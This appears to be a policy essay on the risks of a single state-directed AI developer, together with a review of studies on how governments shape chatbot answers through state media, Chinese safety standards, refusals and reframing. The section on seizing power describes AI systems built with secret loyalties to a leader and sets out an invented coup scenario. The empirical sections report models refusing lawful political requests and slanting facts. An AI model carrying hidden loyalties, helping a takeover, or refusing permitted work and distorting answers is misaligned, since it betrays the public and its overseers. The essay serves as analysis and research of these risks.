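Today, a user who dislikes one company's chatbot can switch to another's, and companies improve their products partly to prevent this. Forethought thinks competition also leads developers to sell better systems sooner, to more people and for less money, so a merger would probably leave the public with worse access to advanced AI. A monopoly can still earn revenue by selling last year's model at a high price while keeping the best one for itself. It could not do this for long if a rival were about to release something equally good.

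Users could still run models they had already downloaded, and foreign services might remain available unless the government blocked them. Over a few years, these alternatives might become much less useful than the single developer's model, particularly if most programs and public services had been built around it. Someone who wanted an uncensored answer might then have to use a much less capable model.

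A researcher who believes her employer is hiding a safety problem or twisting a model's answers can now resign and work for a competitor. If there were only one developer, resigning would mean giving up frontier research, at least in that country. Fewer people would resign, and managers would know it. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) recommends that a government project have formal channels for dissent, with a representative to keep complainants anonymous, and stronger legal protection for whistleblowers. These measures would help staff object from inside, but the people they were objecting to might also control the channels.

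A government could leave only one project able to develop frontier AI by controlling the supply of chips, without banning private developers or merging them. Hastings-Woodhouse notes that the Defense Production Act lets the US president control the distribution of materials, services and facilities essential to national defence. If the president used it to give a national project first claim on advanced chips, other companies might be unable to train a frontier model even though doing so remained legal. It is disputed whether the president could do this without the approval of Congress or the courts.

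### The state as owner, customer and regulator

With only one developer, a regulator loses its strongest sanction, which is suspending a company's model. If there are five companies and one breaks the rules, the regulator can suspend its model and government departments can use the other four. Suspending the only developer's model might leave hospitals, ministries and the army without a system they depend on, so the developer's managers could reasonably expect the regulator to back down. This would also be true of a private monopoly. Kalash's worry about a government that owns, buys from and regulates the same company applies however many companies there are, since a state with shares in five developers may treat all five leniently to protect its dividends.

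A single project and the government could also become too close. Forethought points out that the president has limited attention and that officials can integrate one project into the government much more tightly than several. This would give the project resources besides AI and make each side less able to check the other. Officials who wanted the AI to answer a political question differently would have to deal with only one set of managers, whose budget and careers might depend on those officials.

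Secrecy makes outside checks even weaker. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, recalls that the Manhattan Project drew on an account that officials concealed from the cabinet, the vice-president and Congress, and that there was no public debate about using the bomb. A chatbot with hundreds of millions of users could not be secret in the same way, but its strongest internal version could be, and so could officials' instructions to its developer. Several companies under military contract might also keep secrets, but all of them would have to stay quiet.

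### Seizure of power and secret loyalties

The most serious objection to a single developer is that someone could use it to take over the country. Davidson and colleagues analyse this danger for AI systems that surpass the best human experts in fields such as weapons development, strategy and hacking. They identify three things that would make a coup easier: systems that openly obey one leader, systems with secret loyalties (hidden dispositions to serve one person or group), and exclusive access to the most powerful capabilities.

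AI systems that openly obey a ruler matter because rulers have always needed other people to carry out their orders, and those people can refuse. In 1973 the US attorney general and his deputy resigned rather than carry out President Nixon's order to dismiss the Watergate prosecutor. Soldiers sometimes refuse to take part in coups. If AI systems that obeyed one person replaced enough soldiers and officials, such refusals would no longer protect anyone. A head of state could demand obedient systems from every supplier, however many there were. Having several suppliers would help if at least one refused and the armed forces didn't give its contracts to the others.

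Secret loyalties are more dangerous when there is only one developer. They are harder to find, because there may be no outsiders with the expertise to check the systems. And if the government and the armed forces buy all their AI from that developer, an undetected loyalty could be present in all the AI they use. Davidson and colleagues worry that one generation of systems could pass a loyalty on to the next, since AI may do most of the work of building its successors. In April 2025, they thought it would still be very difficult to insert a sophisticated secret loyalty into a prominent system without anyone noticing.

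Having more suppliers, however, makes it more likely that at least one is compromised. If each of five military suppliers had an independent 10% chance of being compromised, the chance that at least one was compromised would be 41%, and a plotter may not need the whole army. Davidson and colleagues give examples of coups by tiny forces, such as about 150 soldiers in Gabon in the 1960s and 10 in Ghana in 1981. Small forces succeed when nobody stops them, so dividing the contracts among several developers reduces the risk only if the uncompromised systems, or the people in charge of them, can notice a coup and resist it. If they can, one compromised supplier out of five is far less dangerous than a compromised monopoly.

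The number of developers has its clearest effect on exclusive access. Companies already use new models internally for months before selling them. Those months may matter much more if AI takes over AI research. Davidson estimates a 40% chance that, in the four months after AI fully automates that research, software improvements alone would produce as much progress as three years at recent rates. Three years is roughly the time between GPT-2, which could barely write a coherent page, and ChatGPT. If several developers had similar capabilities, rivals would soon match any advance one of them made. Davidson and colleagues think a government that centralised development could give its project a lead of many years.

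An invented scenario shows how the dangers of having a single developer could combine. In 2030, an American programme called Project Prometheus centralises frontier AI. Its director gradually replaces the human researchers with AI systems that answer only to him, and has these systems make all later ones secretly loyal to him. Outside testers find nothing because the project is so far ahead of them. The armed forces buy the systems, and when the president tries to escalate a foreign conflict, the director has robots surround the White House.

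Several of these steps could happen without a merger. A private chief executive might also replace most of his staff, perhaps with less interference than a public official would face. Davidson and colleagues say the danger would remain serious even if there were a few similarly capable companies. Having a single developer matters most at two points in the scenario, when the outside testers fail and when the armed forces have no other supplier. The scenario also depends on the armed forces relying on robots that can act without human soldiers. A merger well before then would leave time to add safeguards, but it would also give a government time to get used to having no competing developers to turn to.

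Experts who worry about concentrated power disagree about how a national project would affect "misuse", partly because they use the word differently. Barnett and Scher rate the risk of misuse as low for a US National Project, but they mean misuse by outsiders such as terrorists and criminals. Belfield ranks a national project as more prone to misuse than private companies or a US-led alliance, because he is thinking of misuse by the people in charge. He also ranks it the most secure of the three. These judgements are compatible, because a national project might protect the public from many outsiders while giving a few insiders more power over the public.

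Some people object to a single all-powerful AI project even if the people running it behave well. On the philosopher Philip Pettit's account of freedom, a slave with a kind master is still unfree, because the master could become cruel at any time. Everyone outside the project might be in a similar position. A more practical worry is that great power changes the people who hold it. Most people behave decently partly because they depend on others who can criticise, refuse or leave them. Someone with many obedient AI systems would not need these people, and the position might attract those who want to be free of such dependence.

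How much this worry applies to a project depends on its design. An ordinary public laboratory with a modest lead and a legislature that can cut its budget would have nothing close to absolute power. Forethought accepts that checks and balances could limit a single project, but considers them less robust than competition because they would depend on policy, which is easier to abandon than pressure from rivals is to ignore.

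### Which failures depend on the number of developers?

When we compare one developer with several under the same government, these failures fall into three groups. In the table, we assume that the single developer is the only one in its country and that several developers would have some independence.

| Failure | What would happen with several developers | Effect of having only one |
|---|---|---|
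| One developer's decision removes an answer from every domestic frontier model | Each developer would have to make the same decision | Creates it |
| Testers have no domestic frontier model to compare | They could compare several, despite shared errors | Creates it |
| Dissenting researchers cannot move to another domestic frontier developer | They could join a rival | Creates it |
| A regulator cannot suspend the only supplier | It could suspend one and use the others | Creates it |
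| The developer hides malpractice | Rivals might expose it, though each could wait for another | Makes it worse |
| The developer keeps its best systems from the public | Competition would shorten the delay | Makes it worse |
| Insiders use secret loyalties or exclusive access to seize power | Still possible, but others might detect or resist it | Makes it worse |
| Officials privately press for politically slanted answers | They would have to persuade several developers | Makes it worse |
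| A content law binds every developer | The same law would apply | Unrelated |
| Shared training text gives every model the same slant | The same slant would appear | Unrelated |
| State ownership encourages lenient regulation | The state could own several developers | Unrelated |

The first group depends on there being no good foreign alternative. If citizens could freely use a frontier model from another country, a national monopoly would still end domestic competition, but it couldn't cut them off from every strong model, as a single worldwide developer could. An international project that included most advanced economies might therefore be worse for access to uncensored answers than a national one, even if it were much less likely to serve one president.

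Whether having a single developer makes ideological direction worse depends on how the government imposes it. If a parliament passes a public law that every chatbot must obey, merging the developers changes little. If an official has to rely on a quiet request, he has more people to persuade when there are five developers, and it is more likely that one will refuse or publish the request.

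## How can a government shape what a language model says?

A government can influence a model's answers at every stage, from the web pages the model is trained on to the licence a company needs to offer it. Some methods work even on foreign companies that the government can't command, while others need a law or a developer that follows the government's orders.

### Text on the open web

Developers train language models largely on web pages, so a government that controls its country's media can affect those models, even without intending to, by publishing a lot of free text and stopping its critics from publishing theirs.

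The best evidence that a government can shape what a language model says is *State media control influences large language models* (Waight, Yang and colleagues, 2026), six linked studies published in *Nature* in May. The researchers began with two collections of what they call state-coordinated media. The first held 530,694 articles from commercial and party newspapers that they traced to scripts written by the Chinese government. The second held 198,872 articles from Xuexi Qiangguo, an app that teaches Xi Jinping Thought.

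They looked for this text in CulturaX, an open training set built from a public archive of web pages. For each document they counted every run of five consecutive words, then compared the counts using cosine similarity:

Σ*a<sub>i</sub>b<sub>i</sub>* / (√Σ*a<sub>i</sub>*² × √Σ*b<sub>i</sub>*²)

Here *a<sub>i</sub>* and *b<sub>i</sub>* are the numbers of times that run *i* appears in the two documents. The result is 0 if the documents share no five-word run and 1 if their counts are identical. The researchers treated a score of 0.2 or more as a match, and people who read the matched pairs generally suspected copying. About 3.1 million Chinese documents, 1.64% of the total, matched.

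The share was much higher among documents that mentioned political leaders or institutions, ranging from 3.28% to 23.98% depending on the leader or institution. Only 12% of the matching documents came from a known government or news site, so a developer who excluded those sites would still collect most of the matching text.

There were also about 41 times as many matches as documents from Chinese Wikipedia's own site. This comparison undercounts Wikipedia's text, because it includes copies of state media anywhere on the web but ignores copies of Wikipedia. When the researchers searched for copies of both, the ratio was 12 to 1.

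OpenAI and Anthropic don't publish their training data, so the researchers tested what the companies' models had memorized. They chose 1,000 twenty-word phrases that were distinctive of state media, gave five models the first ten words of each, and checked whether the models produced something very close to the rest. The models did so for 3% to almost 10% of the phrases, at least as often as for typical phrases from other Chinese web pages. The models had probably seen the state text in training, but the test can't show how much of it.

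Waight and colleagues tested whether such text changes a model's answers by giving extra pretraining to Llama 2 13B, a small open model from Meta that had seen very little Chinese. They trained one version on scripted articles, another on unscripted articles from state-controlled newspapers with similar topics and dates, and a third on general Chinese web pages. All the versions then had the same post-training in English. The researchers asked them 144 questions about China, and GPT-4o judged whether each answer was more favourable to the government than the original model's.

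If the extra pretraining had no effect, the new model would win about half the time. After 6,400 scripted articles, it won almost 80% of the time. The other two kinds of text had a smaller effect in the same direction. After 64,000 scripted articles, the model denied that China was an autocracy and called it a democracy, while the version trained on general web pages still called it an autocracy. The effect was strongest in Chinese and spread most to languages with overlapping characters, such as Japanese.

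This is the only one of the six studies that changed a model's training data, so it is the best evidence that state media can cause a slant. It doesn't show how large the slant is in commercial models. Llama was trained on the articles last, and models tend to be influenced most by their most recent training data, whereas a commercial developer would mix the same articles with trillions of other words. The 80% figure also measures how often an answer was more favourable, not how much more favourable it was.

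### Different answers in different languages

A model draws more on Chinese text when it answers in Chinese, so if commercial models had learned from Chinese state media, they should describe the Chinese government more favourably in Chinese than in English. Waight and colleagues put the same questions to GPT-3.5 in both languages and translated the answers, so that nine research assistants could compare them without knowing the original language of each. The assistants chose the Chinese answer as the more favourable 75.3% of the time for questions about China, and 52.8% of the time, which is close to chance, for other questions.

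The researchers then used AI judges to compare answers from more models. The judges rated the Chinese-language answer as more favorable to China 88.2% of the time for Claude Opus and 68.8% for the smaller Claude Sonnet. GPT-4o also showed a larger gap than GPT-3.5. Several of the models also gave more favorable answers about Russia and North Korea in Chinese.

The pattern persisted with real questions about Xi Jinping or the Communist Party that people had typed into ChatGPT or posted on Chinese question-and-answer sites. In a sample of political requests to ChatGPT in Chinese, half asked it to write something, such as a school essay or a work document. Slanted text can therefore appear under a person's name, which makes readers even less likely to suspect its origin.

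Finally, the researchers looked at 37 countries that are each home to at least 70% of the speakers of their national language. They put about 134 questions per country to four models, in English and in that language. The less free a country's media, the more the answers in its own language tended to favour its leaders and institutions compared with the answers in English. In the countries with the freest media, the two sets of answers differed little, or the national-language answers were slightly less favourable. Comparing with Spanish or Chinese instead of English gave essentially the same results.

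This last result is a correlation, and countries without a free press differ from others in many ways. Their languages may have less text online, for example, or their citizens may praise the government out of fear or conviction without copying any newspaper. The comparisons between Chinese and English have a similar weakness. Changing the language does change the answer, but the reason could be post-training or the general attitudes of Chinese writers. Censorship also influences what those writers publish, so some of these alternatives are still forms of state influence. Waight and colleagues accept that no single study settles the matter and argue that state control of the media best explains all six together. That seems reasonable, but nobody outside the companies can say how much of the slant comes from state control of the media.

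These studies also tested old models. The researchers collected the answers between November 2023 and early 2025, and developers have since replaced those models several times. Solomon Messing, a co-author, therefore built a website that repeats the main tests on models that were current when the paper came out, including GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Messing reports a correlation of −0.89 between press freedom and favourable answers across 38 countries (the original 37 plus China). Press freedom therefore statistically accounts for about 79% of the variation between countries (0.89 squared), whatever the underlying cause. According to *Model Audit*, a page on the website, every commercial model tested still gave more favourable answers about Chinese leaders and institutions in Chinese.

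The old and new figures aren't strictly comparable. Messing used a panel of six AI judges for most of the new tests and left out any question that a model refused in either language, which removed 23.8% of the questions for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Newer models also completed far more of the state-media phrases from memory. But *Memorization Evidence*, another page on the site, shows that they were given different instructions and room for longer answers, which may explain part of the increase.

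### How China turns a ban into a test

China also regulates the models themselves. Its Interim Measures for generative AI apply to services offered to the public on the mainland. The Cyberspace Administration of China, which regulates the internet, published a draft in April 2023 and issued the final version with six other agencies on 10 July (US Library of Congress, *China*, 2023). Article 4 requires providers to uphold "core socialist values" and bans content that incites people to overthrow the socialist system, harms the national image or undermines national unity, among other things.

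An engineer can't train a model on a phrase like "harms the national image" until somebody decides which answers it covers. Article 17 gives companies a strong reason to decide, because it requires any provider whose service could influence public opinion or mobilise people to carry out a security assessment and file its algorithm with the authorities. *生成式人工智能服务算法备案和安全评估要求初步分析* (2023), a guide by the Chinese law firm Han Kun, calls these two steps the core regulatory requirements for such products.

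A national standards committee set out the details of the assessment in February 2024, in a document that CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, translated as *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2024). A fuller national standard followed in April 2025 and took effect on 1 November that year. It is formally a recommendation, but its stated purpose includes supporting the filing process. Its drafters include a research institute of the Ministry of Public Security and companies such as Baidu, Alibaba, Huawei and DeepSeek, so some of the firms being assessed helped write the standard.

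An appendix to the English text, CSET's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2026), divides the banned content into 31 risks. Eight come under core socialist values and closely follow Article 4. Nine are kinds of discrimination, and the other 14 cover matters such as privacy, trade secrets and unreliable medical information. Much of the list would be uncontroversial in a democracy.

Before training begins, the standard limits which data a developer may use. The developer must check a sample from each source, such as a website, and reject the whole source if more than 5% of its content is "illegal and unhealthy". If six articles in every hundred on a foreign news site harm China's national image, the developer can't use the other 94 either. The developer must then filter the remaining data. In a manual check of at least 4,000 items, at least 96% should be acceptable.

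A related standard covers training data in more detail. CSET's *Cybersecurity Technology—Safety Specifications for Generative Artificial Intelligence Pre-Training* translates a draft of the standard and notes that safety in the draft includes censoring criticism of Communist Party rule. China issued the final version in April 2025, but CSET had not found a public copy of the full text when it published the translation.

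In post-training, developers must treat the safety of the model's answers as one of the main measures of quality. People who label training examples must study the relevant laws and pass an assessment. A second person must approve every example meant to teach the model safe behaviour.

To test the finished model, the assessor builds a bank of at least 2,000 questions covering all 31 risks, updates it every month, and puts at least 1,000 of the questions to the model. At least 90% of the answers must contain none of the risks. The test uses the model's raw answers, before any filter has altered them, so a company has to change the model itself and can't pass by putting a strict filter on an otherwise uncensored model.

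Companies have some reason to aim higher than 90%. If a model's true pass rate were exactly 90%, it would fail a test of 1,000 randomly sampled questions almost half the time. For a 99% chance of passing, it would need a true rate of about 92%. Companies unsure which answers an official might object to could easily add a much larger margin.

The assessor tests the model on at least 300 questions it should refuse and at least 300 it should answer. The model must refuse at least 95% of the first group and no more than 5% of the second. The second group includes questions about China's political system, history and heroic martyrs, so a company can't pass by having its model refuse every political question. It has to teach the model to discuss these subjects acceptably.

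The standard still leaves a lot to the assessor, which may be the company itself. For example, companies need a list of at least 10,000 forbidden keywords, but the minimums for the political and discrimination categories add up to only 2,500. The assessor must also write its own procedure for recognising a violation. CSET adds that it is unclear how enforceable the stricter requirements are, because Chinese AI companies compete fiercely and release new models quickly.

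### Filters, search results and licences

The Chinese standard also covers the filters on a running service. Developers must update their keyword list at least weekly and suspend users who repeatedly type forbidden material. They must also employ enough monitors for the size of the service, who must keep up with national policy. If the model runs on a phone, the phone must have its own keyword filter, which updates when the phone connects to the internet.

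A government can also influence answers through search results, because many chatbots now search the web before they respond. In a 2026 report, the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington think tank, argues that chatbots often send readers to state media because it is free, while major Western outlets charge for access and block AI companies' crawlers. A government that pays for free news can therefore influence chatbots' answers without asking an AI company for anything.

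Gazzetta's *The engine behind the answer*, an audit of answers about Iran in Persian, found that different models' answers nearly converged when the models received identical search results. The finding is tentative because an AI model did the scoring and no second human scorer checked it. If it is right, competing models that rely on one search index may offer less variety than they appear to.

Licensing lets a government decide which models people can use. On 31 July 2023, two weeks before China's Interim Measures took effect, a leading app store announced the removal of nearly 100 apps that offered ChatGPT in China. The store said, as quoted by Han Kun, that the apps lacked a licence required under earlier rules. The removal restricted access to ChatGPT without requiring OpenAI to change its answers. Licensing can also influence a model indirectly, because a company that needs a licence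 will train its model to qualify for one.

### Which methods leave traces?

Outsiders can detect some of these methods much more easily than others. If a method builds a slant into the model's weights, anyone who copies the weights also copies the slant.

| Method | Evidence an outsider could look for | Does the effect travel with the weights? |
|---|---|---|
| Filling the web with state text, or removing criticism | State phrases in public training sets; answers that differ by language | Yes, including in models made abroad |
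| Selecting training data | Gaps in what the model knows, unless the developer publishes its data | Yes |
| Post-training | Differences from the pretrained version or from earlier releases | Yes, though further training can weaken it |
| System prompts and filters | Differences between the official app and the bare weights | No |
| Influencing search results | The sources that the chatbot cites | No |
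| Licensing | Missing apps, public rules and registers | No, but training done to get the licence does |

Text missing from the training data is probably the hardest of these problems to repair. If a developer publishes a model's weights, other people can train the model to stop refusing questions about a massacre. But if the training data included no reliable account of the massacre, they also have to notice that the facts are missing and supply them.

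Comparing a model's answers in two languages can also fail to reveal a slant. On the Messing website, the Chinese answers of DeepSeek V4 Pro, a recent Chinese model, were more pro-China than its English ones in only 59% of comparisons on questions about China. The gap was small because the English answers were already strongly pro-government, describing China's system as a "whole-process people's democracy", a phrase from state media. The slant became obvious only when the researchers compared different developers' models in the same language. DeepSeek V4 Pro was the most pro-China in both English and Chinese, with about 40 times the odds of the average model.

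### What would a single state developer add?

In China, officials influence a model's answers indirectly, through laws, standards and each company's interpretation of them. A cautious company may block harmless questions, while a more commercial one may do as little as it can without being penalized. Because each company compiles its own keywords and test questions, one model may discuss a subject that another avoids.

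A single state developer could skip most of this. An official could tell its managers what the model should say about yesterday's protest, and they could change the system prompt that afternoon and the post-training soon afterwards. They could also change the pretraining data. If state-coordinated articles made up 1.64% of the Chinese documents, as in CulturaX, and the developer used each of them ten times as often as any other document, their share of the Chinese training text would rise to about 14%. Outsiders might not know about these changes, whereas anyone can read China's standard for chatbots.

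The Llama experiment provides a little evidence that direct instruction works better than supervision. Government-scripted articles moved the model further than similar articles that state-controlled newspapers wrote themselves. But the experiment compared newspaper articles, not ways of running an AI developer, so it doesn't support a firm conclusion.

Officials couldn't dictate every answer because people ask chatbots about too many subjects. On most of them, the developer's staff would still have to interpret general guidance, much as Chinese companies do now. The main difference is that staff could ask an official when they were unsure, and the official could correct them privately.

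How much a government would gain from directing a single AI producer depends on what it can already do. China might gain speed and secrecy, but perhaps not much extra control over the subjects its leaders care about most, since DeepSeek V4 Pro is already so favourable to those leaders. A government whose constitution or voters wouldn't allow a content law like China's could gain much more. It might be able to give its own laboratory instructions that it could never impose on private companies.

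## What do tests of existing models show about state direction?

China's published rules set out what its government wants from chatbots, but they don't show how the models behave. Some researchers have tested that by asking models from different countries the same questions. Others have given a single model requests that differ in only one detail, such as the city, which rules out many innocent explanations for a refusal.

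### Comparing models from different countries

In *Political censorship in large language models originating from China* (2026), Jennifer Pan and Xu Xu put 145 political questions to nine Chinese and non-Chinese text models. They measured how often each model refused, how long its answers were and how often an answer was completely inaccurate. The Chinese models refused substantially more often, especially on subjects that are sensitive in China. The gap between Chinese and non-Chinese models was much larger than the gap between questions in Chinese and in English. In *How China-Origin Vision-Language Models Move from Refusal to Reframing in State Alignment* (2026), Yang, Liu and colleagues extended this work to models that read images. They report that Pan and Xu attribute the difference between Chinese and non-Chinese models to China's 2023 rules on generative AI and the enforcement campaigns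 that followed.

*What Large Language Models Do Not Talk About* (Noels, Bied and colleagues, 2025) covered more countries, analysing 156,486 answers from 14 American, Chinese, Russian, French and Israeli models to requests for information about 2,371 political figures, in up to six languages. Only 3.3% of the answers were refusals, but these often concerned people from the developer's own country. The Russian models GigaChat and YandexGPT refused most often in Russian and about people born in Russia. DeepSeek and Alibaba's Qwen refused more often about Chinese figures than about others. For instance, DeepSeek declined to describe Liu Xiaobo, the dissident who won the Nobel Peace Prize.

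Yet a version of Google's Gemini with its default safety filters on refused most often when asked about people from the US and other developed countries. The US has no equivalent of China's content law, so a company may avoid domestic politics for its own reasons.

Noels and colleagues also looked for omissions. An AI judge recorded whether each answer praised or accused the person in connection with human rights, development goals or international crimes. They counted an omission when a model left out a point that at least 80% of the models mentioned. Baidu's Wenxiaoyan rarely refused to discuss Chinese figures but left out a lot. This result is shaky, because only 9 of the 57 Chinese-born figures had any crime, either alleged against them or opposed by them, that enough models mentioned in English. Most of the models were also Western, so the test partly measures distance from a Western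 consensus. Wenxiaoyan's answers were also short, which could explain some of the omissions.

In *Detection Is Cheap, Routing Is Learned*, Frank (2026) tried to separate political censorship from general caution by pairing 32 questions that are sensitive in China with similar ones about other places. For example, he paired a question about the Tiananmen massacre with one about the Kent State shootings in Ohio. He tested 46 models and got usable results from 38. Qwen3-8B and Baidu's ERNIE censored the China questions 74 percentage points more often than their counterparts. The difference was under 10 points for 29 models, including all the leading Western ones he tested. The main Western exception was Amazon's Nova, at 38 points, and Frank suggests its training data may be the cause.

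An earlier run with only eight pairs had given very different results. When Frank used all 32 pairs, Moonshot's Kimi-K2 fell from 88 points to 9, and ERNIE rose from −50 to +74. A few questions about Tiananmen are therefore not enough to rank models.

Country averages also depend heavily on which models a researcher includes. *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) tested four Chinese and four American models on 58 requests for help with abuses such as rigging an election or planning a coup, and 58 requests involving non-political harms of similar severity. The Chinese models refused 88.8% of the political requests and the American ones 64.7%. This gap was 18.4 points larger than the gap on the other harms. But about a quarter of all the ways to split the eight models into two groups of four give a difference at least that large. Without GPT-4o and Gemini, the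 gap on political requests disappears, because the two remaining American models also refused 88.8% on average. Refusing to help plan a coup is also not good evidence of censorship.

### What DeepSeek leaves out

Qiu, Zhou and Ferrara (2025), in *Information Suppression in Large Language Models*, examined one model in more detail. They took 646 topics from an archive of articles that Chinese authorities had suppressed, and asked DeepSeek-R1 in Chinese to comment on each. R1 writes out its reasoning before it answers, so they could check whether the topic's key words survived from the reasoning into the answer:

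Relevance score = 100 × (topic words in the answer) / (topic words in the reasoning)

Only 12 topics (1.9%) produced no answer. Four of them triggered the error message "Content Exists Risk", and eight returned a blank. Another 72 topics (about 11%) had a relevance score of zero, meaning that the reasoning mentioned the topic but the answer used none of its key words. Most of these 72 involved criticism of the government or its leaders, or calls for collective action. A test that counted only missing answers would have overlooked 72 of the 84 affected topics. Neither problem occurred with 20 comparison topics, such as global warming and the death of Queen Elizabeth II.

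The 11% figure is a rough estimate of how often DeepSeek avoided the topic. It could be too high, since an answer can discuss a subject without repeating its name, or too low, since an answer may repeat every key word and still be misleading.

The evidence of slant is weaker. Qiu and colleagues gave R1's reasoning to another DeepSeek model, V3, and treated its response as what R1 would have said without interference. On specific events, R1's actual answers used words such as "oversight", "law" and "media" less often than V3's did. On broad themes, they used "innovation" and "enhance" more often. Both words are common in the *People's Daily*, the Communist Party's newspaper, though "innovation" is also common in business language. V3 also comes from the same company as R1, and it may have reviewed the reasoning instead of answering from it, which would change its vocabulary.

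### Changing only the place

Liu and colleagues' main experiment avoids most of the problems with comparing countries. They gave 216 political requests to each of ten models, the same eight as before plus two small models with public weights. In each request, an "ordinary citizen" asked for help with a lawful, non-violent activity related to one of 18 policies. The citizen either supported or opposed the government, and wanted either to organise other people or to write something alone.

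Each request came in three versions, identical except for the cities and the name of the government. A request about the minimum wage, for example, mentioned Guangzhou and Wuhan, Lyon and Marseille, or the fictional Riverton and Oakvale. These are the shares that the models refused in English:

| Models | Set in China | Set in a foreign democracy | Set in a fictional place |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four Chinese | 86.1% | 24.0% | 28.5% |
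| Four American | 22.9% | 0.0% | 0.3% |
| Two small open models | 36.8% | 22.2% | 22.2% |

The Chinese models' refusal rate was 62 percentage points higher when the request concerned China than when it concerned a foreign democracy. The activity was the same, so general caution can't explain the difference. The models also treated foreign and fictional cities much alike, so they weren't reacting to place names as such. Kimi gave a practical plan when a user wanted to organise a petition in a Canadian city, but recommended official channels when the cities were Chinese.

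The American models also refused more often when a request concerned China. Their developers may have trained them to be cautious because organising a protest there can be dangerous, or the models may have learned the caution from Chinese text. A model can therefore show this gap in refusals without direction from the Chinese state. However, the gap was nearly three times as large in the Chinese models, and that difference is better evidence of state direction than the existence of a gap.

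Liu and colleagues repeated the experiment in Chinese with the four Chinese models. The gap in refusals between requests about China and requests about foreign countries shrank to 18 points. But 23% of the answers in Chinese gave only partial or heavily qualified help, compared with 2% in English. Counting such answers as failures to help raised the gap to 32 points. AI reviewers classified the answers, and human coders agreed closely with them on a sample of 480, but the classification of the Chinese-language answers was still preliminary.

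### Organising and criticising

In 2013 Gary King, Jennifer Pan and Margaret Roberts found that censors of Chinese social media often left harsh criticism of the government alone but removed posts that might bring people together to act. One explanation is that rulers can learn about corrupt officials and failed policies from criticism, while an organised crowd can threaten them even if it begins by supporting them.

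The Chinese models followed a similar pattern. They refused 59.7% of requests to organise others and 32.6% of requests to write alone, a difference of 27 points. The refusal rate was only 15 points higher for requests opposing the government than for requests supporting it. For supporters of the government, refusals rose from 23.6% for writing to 53.7% for organising, and for opponents they rose from 41.7% to 65.7%. The models were therefore more likely to refuse a citizen who wanted to hold a peaceful rally for a government policy than one who wanted to write an article against it.

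These averages conceal large differences between companies:

| Model | Refused when set in China | Refused when set abroad | Extra refusals for organising |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doubao (ByteDance) | 98.6% | 61.1% | +49 points |
| DeepSeek | 90.3% | 11.1% | −2 points |
| Qwen3.8 Max (Alibaba) | 70.8% | 12.5% | +42 points |
| Kimi K2.6 (Moonshot) | 84.7% | 11.1% | +19 points |

All four models were much more likely to refuse when the request concerned China, but DeepSeek was not especially likely to refuse requests about organising. The Chinese models were also 8 points more likely to refuse help with organising something harmless, such as a charity book drive, than with writing about it. Subtracting this leaves about 19 points that seem specific to politics. With so few models, this remainder could be due to chance (p = 0.26 when each of the four models counts as one observation). The evidence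 that refusals depend on the country is therefore stronger than the evidence that they depend on collective action.

The models were also stricter than the censors of 2013 in that they refused 42% of requests to write criticism alone, without organising anyone. To test whether the models could tell such criticism from attempts to organise people, Liu and colleagues asked them to classify the requests instead of fulfilling them. DeepSeek, Qwen and Kimi correctly labelled solitary criticism as non-mobilising 95% of the time, but they had refused about a fifth of the requests they labelled this way. Doubao often refused even to classify requests to organise political activity in China.

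If companies refuse this much out of caution towards the regulator, the government loses some criticism it might have found useful. A single state developer that could check with officials might refuse less and still give the government more effective control, so the refusal rate is a poor measure of state power.

### From refusing to reframing

A model can also answer in a way that promotes the government's account of events, which Yang and colleagues call state-aligned framing. They tested seven Chinese and two non-Chinese image-reading models in 21,708 trials, using 200 core images, altered copies of some of them, and questions that named the subject without showing it. One answer described a column of tanks on Chang'an Avenue in Beijing as a "military parade".

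The Chinese models reframed 12.9% of their answers and the other models 4.0%. The size of this difference depended on who judged the answers, and it was not statistically significant at the level of whole models after correction for multiple tests. Language had a clearer effect, with every model reframing more often in Chinese than in English (16.0% against 5.9% overall). Refusals were slightly less common in Chinese, so counting only refusals would have made the models look freer in Chinese.

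Frank also tested some Qwen models on 16 accusatory or provocative questions in Chinese, using an AI judge to score the answers from 1 (neutral) to 5 (pure Communist Party talking points). The table combines the two studies to compare successive generations of Qwen, though the image-reading and text versions of Qwen2.5 and Qwen3 are different models.

| Generation | Refused (Yang and colleagues) | Reframed (Yang and colleagues) | Refused out of 16 (Frank) | Average slant, 1 to 5 (Frank) |
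|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2 | 9.0% | 4.8% | Not tested | Not tested |
| Qwen2.5 | 5.4% | 7.2% | 1 | 4.33 |
| Qwen3 | 2.0% | 21.4% | 4 | 4.83 |
| Qwen3.5 | 4.6% | 33.0% | 0 | 5.00 |

In both studies, the newest generation refused less often than at least one predecessor but gave the most slanted answers. Microsoft's Phi-4 refused four of Frank's 16 questions, but its answers to the rest scored only 1.83 for slant. Qwen3.5 answered every question and got the maximum score for slant, so refusals alone would make Phi-4 appear the more censored of the two.

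Automated tests that look for phrases typical of refusals can't correct this mistake. When Yang and colleagues ran such a test on the answers in their study, it caught 73% of the refusals but only 4.6% of the reframed answers. Someone has to compare each answer with the known facts, which takes much more work than searching for phrases.

Several things make the trend uncertain. Refusals did not fall steadily in either study. Yang and colleagues' test for a trend gives p = 0.083, the lowest value possible with four generations, because 2 of the 24 possible orders are perfectly steady (one rising and one falling). The generations also differ in size and design. Typical answers grew from 203 characters in Qwen2 to 806 in Qwen3.5, and a longer answer has more room for a slanted sentence. All four generations come from one company, so the results don't establish that Chinese developers in general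 are moving from refusal to reframing.

Frank's comparison of answers in Chinese suggests that Chinese models differ in how often their answers contain propaganda. Human reviewers found propaganda in 94% of Qwen2.5's answers and 78% of those from a small version of DeepSeek-R1. They found none in the answers of GLM-4, from the Chinese company Zhipu, and rated 88% of GLM-4's answers accurate.

The AI judges add more uncertainty. In Yang and colleagues' study, they missed more than half of the reframed answers that a majority of human experts identified. In Frank's study, they found political evasion two to three times as often as human raters did. The exact percentages are therefore less reliable than the large differences between models.

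### Several companies under one state

A Chinese model differs from an American one in its training text, its engineers' choices, its intended customers and the law its developer must obey. Researchers can't assign models to countries at random, so a comparison between countries can't isolate the effect of the law. Liu and colleagues' experiment shows that a model treats China differently, but it doesn't show when this difference arose or who wanted it. A better test would compare versions of the same model from just before and just after a change in the rules.

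The evidence of state direction is stronger when the tests are considered alongside the Chinese standard, because it would be surprising if the standard's political requirements had no effect. But none of these studies can show how much of the models' restrictiveness about China comes from those requirements.

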